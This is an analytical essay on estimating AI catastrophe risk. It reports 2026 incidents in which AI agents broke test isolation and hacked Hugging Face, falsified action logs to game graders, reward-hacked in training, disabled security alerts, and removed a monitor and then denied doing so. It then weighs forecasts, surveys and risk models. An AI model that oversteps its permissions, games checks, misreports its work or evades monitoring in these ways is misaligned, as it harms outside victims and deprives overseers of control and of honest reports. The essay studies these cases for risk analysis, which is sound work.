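An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but some found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system, and some got online.

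*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

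Most of the agents joined the attack hoping to find out how the scoring worked. Many had tasks with no solution. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed in their reasoning that an automated judge would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

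The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credit, and OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The records were so long that AI agents had to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught the agents making errors and could not rule out deliberate distortion. The figures on motives therefore deserve some caution, but the break-in itself is not in doubt because Hugging Face detected it independently.

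### Aims that nobody intended

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. A grader that cannot distinguish a solution from a trick will reward both. If a task has no legitimate solution, only a trick can earn a reward.

OpenAI found examples of this when it reviewed its training records. One task asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded the copy. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent gave itself more control over the computer and changed the time anyway, which also earned a reward.

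In one training run behind the internal research model that drove most of the attack, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

In the July test, tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of OpenAI's ExploitGym tasks (198 of 898) but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

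These are measurements, but OpenAI made them on its own systems and with hindsight. The Decoder reports that METR has called for outside investigators to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover that question, so OpenAI's account of the training has still not been independently checked.

It is unclear whether any of this amounts to an unintended aim. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI likewise said its models were pursuing the test and not acting out of malice.

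The warning does not require malice, though. In Omohundro's example, the robot's only goal was to win at chess. The objection is stronger against the idea of a lasting aim, because an agent that works only to pass a test has nothing left to pursue once the test ends. A catastrophe would probably need an aim that persisted or recurred in many systems, and nobody has shown such an aim in these models.

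Many agents also helped others whose tasks were unrelated to their own, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run a risky experiment for the group. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training in authorised teamwork. If so, training had produced a general habit of cooperating that carried over to a situation where nobody wanted it. The helping is better evidence of an unintended aim than the cheating is, because the test gave the agents no reason to help each other.

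### Gaining access and avoiding correction

Two of Omohundro's predictions fit the July incident well, since the agents broke into other machines and gathered credentials and computing resources. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent of them joined the attack. They also had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. According to the theory, agents with many different goals should want such all-purpose resources.

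The transcripts published in August contradict Fortune's July report that the AI had not known it was hacking. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

The evidence was weaker for the prediction that systems would resist being switched off. Several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, usually when they believed they had already lost their chance of passing. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some of those still running mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and waited. This behavior is compatible with the theory, in which survival is useful only as a means to other goals, but it is not evidence that these agents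 would have resisted a shutdown.

There is more evidence of agents trying to deceive whatever checks their work. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the records were clearly interested in falsifying the log of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained falsified entries, all of them small trials. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automated judge and very rarely about fooling people.

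In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a review published on 23 October, found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. The company said its newer models are less likely to act destructively.

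Two further cases came from ordinary work inside OpenAI, not from tests. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). In a case discovered on 6 October, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not.

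OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports the company's suggestion that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents followed their instructions too zealously. That seems quite possible for the alerts, but it explains the removal of the monitor less well, because the agent also gave a false account of what it had done. However, models make false statements about their work for many reasons. Two cases out of an unknown number of coding jobs are not enough to establish whether models tend to evade monitoring, and OpenAI is building tests to find out.

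### Whether oversight would fail

OpenAI had more than two months of signs before the attack. OpenAI's report lists them:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to break through an internal system to reach the internet |
| 26 May | Agents succeed, and an internal team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
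| 4–5 July | Agents overload the internal system, and responders find that it has been compromised |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, but accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. In early July, its incident leaders had not understood that agents were communicating, although another team had seen it in May. Oversight here failed for a time, then recovered with help from the victim.

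Narayanan and Kapoor would probably read this as a failure of ordinary engineering. They argue that people can control AI without first giving it perfect aims, by limiting its access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it, much as they control other hazardous technology. Industry critics quoted by the Associated Press also blame many of the incidents on lax security at the companies. Much in OpenAI's report supports these views. The company concluded that old rules, such as giving each program as little access as possible, remain vital, and it has since tightened security on its networks. It says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but a system is likely to do well when its designers test it on an incident they already understand.

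But the safeguards have to hold against systems that search for gaps in them. Agents found previously unknown flaws in July, and in October agents switched off or removed part of the monitoring. OpenAI also saw several cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off. If stronger ordinary security makes such incidents rare over the next few years, even as models improve, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will look much more convincing. The October reports cover only a few weeks, which is too short a period to test either side's view.

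Detection can be quick or very slow. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic from its own tests and stopped every run within about an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had been going on since 25 July. On 28 September, the AI evaluator Transluce told the Canadian government about apparent attempts by AI agents to hack a government website in May and June. The attempts were crude and seem to have failed, and Transluce could not say with confidence whose agents had made them.

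### What the test rates measure

AISI's tests provide a count of incidents out of a known number of trials, which warnings about first-of-a-kind threats usually lack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. If the runs were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate would be roughly 4.5 to 14 per cent. They were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

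The average also hides large differences between models, just as the Weather Service's average for all tornadoes hid its better results for severe ones.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Even 21 per cent describes Mythos 5 only under unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. The exercise was hard, and nobody had told the agents to leave outside systems alone. In general, the overall rate of an event *A* is

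P(*A*) = P(*A*|*c*₁)P(*c*₁) + P(*A*|*c*₂)P(*c*₂) + …,

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the different conditions in which people use a model. AISI measured one of these terms, for a condition that ordinary customers never meet. Most ordinary use involves no hacking at all.

Safeguards also make a large difference. In a preliminary experiment after the July incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Applying that reduction to AISI's 8 per cent would give less than one run in a thousand. This calculation mixes different models and tests, so it is only an illustration. It suggests that even a low rate might allow many incidents, because a million equally difficult tasks at that rate could still produce about 800.

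A common objection is that the tests caused the behaviour. *AI agents are going rogue* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their own incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. Some of AISI's prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its task. These faults are a strong reason not to treat the rates as typical, but a weaker explanation of what the agents did. An open connection lets an agent attack a stranger's computer, yet most of AISI's runs had the same connection and involved no such attack. In some runs, Mythos 5 misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

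AISI's doubt is harder to answer, because it cannot be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and its evidence so far is mixed. An agent that takes a real person for part of an exercise has made a dangerous mistake, but its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do if it knew the person was real. This doubt is weaker in OpenAI's case, since agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task.

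None of these rates measures the chance of catastrophe. AISI found no lasting harm from its 10 runs, but that result alone rules out only a chance of serious harm above about 26 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence. It provides almost no evidence about a disaster that might follow one such incident in a million, or none.

### Small incidents as precursors

Small incidents would be useful early signs of a catastrophe if both came about in the same way. On the Ahr, most of the yearly peaks were winter floods, which gave little information about the rare summer floods that did the worst damage. Similarly, a count of AI incidents can mix events that have little in common. In July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam.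 The model did something wrong in the real world, but it did not gain access to anything or evade anyone.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a much better candidate, because it went through most of the chain. The agents worked for days without supervision, used methods that training had rewarded, gained access that nobody had given them and went unnoticed at OpenAI for over a week. The impossible tasks, the improvised messages and the use of an internal system to get online had all appeared in May, on a smaller scale than in July. Someone who had taken the May events seriously could have foreseen the general form of the July attack, if not its target.

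This is one sequence, chosen because it ended badly. To judge how well such signs predict trouble, researchers would also need to know how many similar signs led to nothing. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Researchers cannot calculate a rate from that total without the number of runs that produced the incidents, and without a breakdown by seriousness they can infer little about how often a small incident grows into a larger one. It would help if the companies recorded which safeguard stopped each incident, since incidents that got past several safeguards would be the most informative about a catastrophe.

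There is still no direct evidence for the last step of the chain. Hugging Face could cut the agents off, and OpenAI could shut down the model and rebuild its own systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that some attempts to compromise outside systems in other tests succeeded. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected. These harms were real, but people could contain them. For the harm to be irreversible, AI systems would have to keep operating after people tried to stop them, which nobody has observed on any serious scale, or do something irreversible before anyone noticed. Whether they could do the latter depends on what people connect them to.

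Narayanan and Kapoor consider that last part unlikely. They argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone gave it control of something important, and that a system that misread its instructions in damaging ways would fail that test. This argument holds if behaviour in small tasks predicts behaviour in large ones. The July results give some reason for doubt, because the same models behaved very differently depending on whether a task was solvable and what instructions came with it. A system could do well for months on tasks with honest solutions and behave differently only when given a task without one. The weather model trained without strong storms had a similar hidden weakness, doing well on everyday weather and failing only on the storms that mattered most.

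In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the July attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. It was not literally the last, since more incidents came to light within weeks, but the worry about future warnings is still reasonable. Investigators could follow the July agents' motives because the agents wrote their reasoning openly and rarely tried to hide anything from people. If later models reasoned less openly or hid their actions better, visible incidents might become rarer even as the danger grew.

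## Advanced AI: putting a probability on an event with no precedent

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and the AI incidents of 2026 can't be used to estimate one for a catastrophe, so researchers have estimated it by judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, deriving it from a trusted theory, or pointing to a good record on other questions. They argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

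They don't object to such forecasts as research or as a guide to private decisions. But a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation.

### Why asteroids are different

No asteroid has wiped out humanity either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of that risk. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises. A simple version of the relationship is

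*N*(*E*) = *N*₀ × (*E*/*E*₀)^(−*b*),

where *N*(*E*) is the yearly number of impacts with energy of at least *E*, *N*₀ is the number with at least some smaller energy *E*₀, and *b* sets how quickly impacts become rarer. If *b* were 1, an impact with a million times the energy would be a million times rarer. Data from nuclear tests and some physics then give the energy needed to throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. The curve gives the frequency of impacts that large.

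Extending a curve this way failed badly on the Ahr, where unusual weather seems to have caused the largest floods. It is safer for asteroids because large and small ones obey the same laws of motion.

Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable reference class for AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Some researchers have used assumptions about the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but these estimates don't show how likely people are to lose control of it either.

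The two authors concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. The break-in at Hugging Face, two years after their essay, is a little like a small impact. But nobody knows how much rarer a catastrophe would be than a break-in, or whether the two belong on the same frequency-severity curve.

### Two forecasters and a hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G gives 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower than that.

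The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Let *ε* be G's minimum probability, here 0.01. Only a share *ε* of events have true probabilities below it, and F's average advantage on those events is about *ε*/4, so its average advantage over all events is about *ε*²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. Single scores vary far more by chance, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*). That standard deviation has to be well below *ε*²/4 before F's advantage shows, which takes on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes on the order of 1/*ε*⁶, or a trillion.

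The arithmetic is right, but the comparison would be easier if F and G answered the same questions. Most of the luck would then cancel out, because their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1 per cent. About 100,000 questions would give F a 95 per cent chance of scoring higher, or about 1,100 if every question concerned an event that unlikely.

Larger exaggerations would show up sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1 per cent were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

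Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". Their conclusion about AI extinction still holds, because nobody has 300 comparable events to check. Scoring fails here more because of the lack of similar cases than because of any weakness in the scores themselves.

### What the surveys have found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a prediction tournament on threats to humanity. According to a summary it wrote with Rose Hadshar, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of forecasting geopolitical and other events.

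The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For an AI-caused catastrophe, Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives medians of 12 per cent for experts and 2.1 per cent for superforecasters. A quarter of the experts put the chance of extinction at 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 per cent or more. Participants had months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

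A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

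The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

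| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12 per cent that experts gave in 2022. The panels and questions differ, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, but there is also no clear sign that four years of fast progress have made them more worried.

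In another recent survey, 272 AI experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they revised their answers over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The institute's experts put the chance at 1 per cent by 2030, even with rapid progress. The figures probably differ so much because the two surveys used "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes, though the choice of experts may matter too.

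### Why some people still want numbers

Defenders of these forecasts reply that people who refuse to give a number still make estimates, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which compares two probabilities. They also mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI disaster at only 15 per cent. They would reserve "optimist" for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower. They cite her to show that people interpret the same number very differently, but without her number nobody would have noticed how little "optimist" conveyed.

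Numbers also help people work out what evidence would change their minds. Suppose one person expects AI to cause a national power cut within a few years and another thinks this almost impossible. If it happened, the second person should revise their view of AI far more. Stating both probabilities beforehand makes it harder to explain the event away.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that stating a probability can make a guess look like a measurement. This is a danger when officials see only the median forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask forecasters to publish their reasoning as well.

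The philosopher Huw Price, who developed the high-stakes argument of *Big Bang, Low Bar* with Matthew Connolly, suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. He also recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Estimates can therefore differ a thousandfold even for a technology already in use.

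Price thinks the worry about Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to AI because people's estimates of disaster are "very far from tiny". That assumes the estimates are worth something, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. His argument supports investigating the risk better than it supports restricting AI. He places the burden of proof on people who would dismiss the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who would limit others' freedom. Both can be right, because monitoring AI systems costs far less than halting their development, and under the cost-loss rule a more expensive measure requires a higher probability of disaster.

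### What a choice of past cases can show

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to find reference classes anyway. He asked how often events somewhat like the arrival of superhuman AI had led to extinction or a comparable failure, and converted those frequencies into rough estimates for a fifty-year period. Four of his classes show how much the estimates differ.

| Reference class | What he estimated | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
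|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |

His estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. He calls the work rough and urges readers to adjust the results. The caution is warranted, since a few of his published averages fall outside the range of the data they are meant to summarise.

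The highest estimate is nearly 1,700 times the lowest, and most of that spread comes from the analyst's choices. Switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean divides the species estimate by 13 and the product estimate by 35. The choice of reference class matters even more. Someone who compares AI to the arrival of humans among other large animals will be far more worried than someone who compares it to asteroids. Neither comparison includes a case of people losing control of a machine.

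The class of threatening inventions looks like the most natural one, but its figures come mostly from an assumption. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so a simple frequency would be zero. Freitas-Groff instead starts from a standard prior, a statement of what to believe before seeing any data. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, his prior gives an estimate of

0.5/(*n* + 1).

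His published range of 0.61 to 6.33 per cent fits counts of about 81 and 7, presumably of single inventions and of broad categories of invention. Another common prior gives 1/(*n* + 2), which would raise these figures to about 1.2 and 11 per cent on the same historical evidence. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody could have recorded an extinction if one had happened. Tegmark and Bostrom raised this problem about colliders.

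Freitas-Groff concludes that worry about AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging, and that most reference classes don't support a better-than-even chance of doom. Both conclusions are reasonable given his list of reference classes, but a different list could change them. A list of only known threats would give a probability of about 1 in 19,000 or 1 in 270,000, depending on which average is used.

His range can still help with some decisions. By the cost-loss rule, a precaution is worthwhile at every probability in the range if it costs less than a ten-thousandth of the loss it would avoid, and at none of them if it costs a fifth of that loss. The dispute about probability matters most for measures whose costs fall in between. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

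### Building a model of the risk

Some researchers want to replace a single overall guess with a model of each step from hazard to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says modellers should first write out these steps and then estimate the likelihood and severity of each. It recommends tools from other industries, such as fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to show which failures could cause it alone and which would have to occur together. An event tree starts with one failure and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard might hold or fail.

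Nuclear engineers first used these methods on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the methods suit reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI system.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list of imagined catastrophes. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate their probabilities and costs. The two groups repeat the process to identify more possible catastrophes before they occur. This is meant to counter the habit of expecting nothing worse than what has already happened. That habit left the floods of 1804 and 1910 off Germany's flood maps.

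Their precedent is an American insurance programme for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and the wind speed. But it told them to assume that the bomb had gone off. Insurers know a lot about the cost of contaminated buildings, but estimating the chance of the attack is much harder. A detailed scenario may also make that estimate worse, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of vivid events, even though each added detail can only make the exact scenario less likely.

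A small invented example shows how such a model works and where its numbers come from. In it, a company uses agents for difficult computer-security tasks.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 50,000 | Guess, though the company would know |
| Chance that an agent attacks an outside system during a task | 0.08% | Rough combination of AISI's and OpenAI's test results |
| Chance that the company's monitoring misses the attack | 10% | Guess that tests could improve |
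| Chance that the victim also fails to stop it | 10% | Guess that tests could partly improve |
| Chance that the harm is then catastrophic | 0.1% | Guess with no similar case to check |

The model predicts 50,000 × 0.0008, or 40, attacks a year. Both safeguards fail in 1 per cent of them, and one in a thousand of those failures becomes a catastrophe, so the yearly chance is 40 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.04 per cent. If the guesses of 0.0008, 0.01 and 0.001 could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the yearly chance could be anywhere from about one in 2.5 million to one in three.

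The calculation also treats the two safeguards as independent. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current models make this kind of assumption without good reason. An agent that can fool one monitoring system can probably fool another. If the victim's safeguard failed half the time when the company's had already failed, the answer would be five times as high. Modellers could estimate such links, but they would have to guess a value for each pair of inputs, and there are 10 pairs with 5 inputs and 45 with 10.

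Evidence can improve some inputs. Suppose the modellers give their 10 per cent guess about monitoring the same weight as one miss in ten tests. If monitoring then misses 3 of 10 real tests, the combined record is 4 misses in 20, so the estimate rises to 20 per cent and the chance of catastrophe doubles. No comparable test exists for the last input, so even if the company measured everything else precisely, the answer would still be uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

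The model is more useful for comparing safeguards. Halving the number of attacks that monitoring misses would halve the risk, whatever the last guess is. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that models with very different totals may still show the same measures helping most.

Flood modellers can check their models against flood records, but AI risk modellers acknowledge that they have no record of AI catastrophes to use. Any set of scenarios will also leave some out, so the total may be too low. Few experts know both AI and the field at risk, and some modellers have tried using AI models in their place, which means relying on the kind of system whose danger they are trying to measure.

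### Forecasters' record on AI

Forecasters do have a track record of predicting how fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at such predictions is meaningful, provided the outcome is clear and matters in practice.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament were known. Experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three tests.

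| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Later forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so the jump is less impressive than it sounds.

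In spring 2026 the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, reports that in a separate survey about 2025, forecasters were about right on test scores, underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

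It is tempting to conclude that superforecasters have underestimated the danger too, because they misjudged progress the most on those three tests. The inference has some force, since the 2026 panel's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely if progress was rapid. But correcting a forecast of progress changes the overall risk less than one might expect. Let *r* be the chance of rapid progress, and ignore anything between rapid and slow. The experts' medians then give a risk of about

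10% × *r* + 2% × (1 − *r*).

Raising *r* from 20 to 60 per cent less than doubles this, from 3.6 to 6.8 per cent. In 2022 the experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', so such a mistake about speed would explain only part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from disagreement about what powerful systems would do and whether people could stop them, and the test scores provide little evidence on either question. Hadshar's summary likewise finds limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI, to the distant future or to events unlike past ones.

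Forecasts of smaller disasters could be tested sooner. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among members of the public. Experts and superforecasters both saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

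## What the cases have in common and where they differ

People who estimate the risk from AI have no earlier AI catastrophe to check their figures against, but they can compare their warning with other warnings.

| Case | Past events to count | Steps tested beforehand | Chances to score the warning | Right and wrong | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic hurricane forecasts | Storms since the 1930s | All, every season | Hundreds a year | Right on tracks, weaker on sudden strengthening | Protected property and evacuated |
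| Flood estimates for the Ahr | 74 yearly peaks, older floods left out | How water flows, not how rare great floods are | One great flood in a lifetime, at most | Far too low | Drew maps that missed much of the danger |
| Pacific tsunami alerts | Many earthquakes, few large tsunamis | Wave speed and, later, height | One every few years | Right on arrival times, many false alarms before seabed sensors | Evacuated, sometimes needlessly |
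| Tsunami warning for Fukushima Daiichi | Three earthquakes in 400 years | How waves spread, not where earthquakes could happen | One | Right that the site could flood, wrong about how badly | Asked for more research |
| CFCs and ozone | None | Main reactions between gases | One, over decades | Right on the cause, wrong on place and speed | Restricted aerosols, then phased out CFCs |
| Ignition of the air | None | Few | Each large nuclear explosion | Fear unfounded | Calculated, then tested the bomb |
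| Disaster at the LHC | None at colliders, countless natural collisions | Much of the physics | Each year of running | No disaster so far | Calculated, then ran the machine |
| Recombinant DNA | None | Few in 1974, several by 1979 | Many experiments | Danger apparently small | Paused, set strict rules, relaxed them |
| Mirror life | None | Some, on single molecules | None yet | Unknown | Limited public funding, no binding ban |
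| Advanced AI | No catastrophe, many small incidents | Early steps | Often for small incidents, never for a catastrophe | Early steps partly confirmed, the rest unknown | Tightened security at companies |

The cases differ in how often warnings can be checked against events, and this difference does not neatly follow the division between nature and technology. The Ahr and Fukushima warnings both concerned recurrent hazards, yet each was really tested only once, and both were too low about how high the water would rise. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, can compare their forecasts with actual storms hundreds of times a year. A hydrologist who estimates a 100-year flood can check that estimate hardly more often than a chemist can check a warning about a new gas.

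The harm was worse than the warnings had indicated on the Ahr, at Fukushima and over Antarctica, but these cases are famous partly for how bad they were, so they do not show that warnings usually understate the danger. The ten cases are also not a random sample, so the share of warnings that proved right among them does not show how often warnings are right in general.

### From storms to technologies

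Suppose someone argues that experts have a good record with storms, so people should believe experts who warn about a new technology. Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a probability, shows what information the argument lacks. The probability of danger after a warning is

P(danger | warning) = *Hs* / [*Hs* + *F*(1 − *s*)],

where *s* is the share of new technologies that would cause a disaster, *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false positive rate.

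If 20 of 1,000 new technologies (2 per cent) would cause a disaster, experts with a hit rate of 90 per cent would warn about 18 of them. With a false positive rate of 5 per cent, they would also warn about 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The chance that a warning is right would then be 18 in 67, or 27 per cent. But if experts warned about half of the harmless technologies, they would raise 490 false alarms, and the chance would be 18 in 508, or 3.5 per cent, not much higher than the 2 per cent before any warning.

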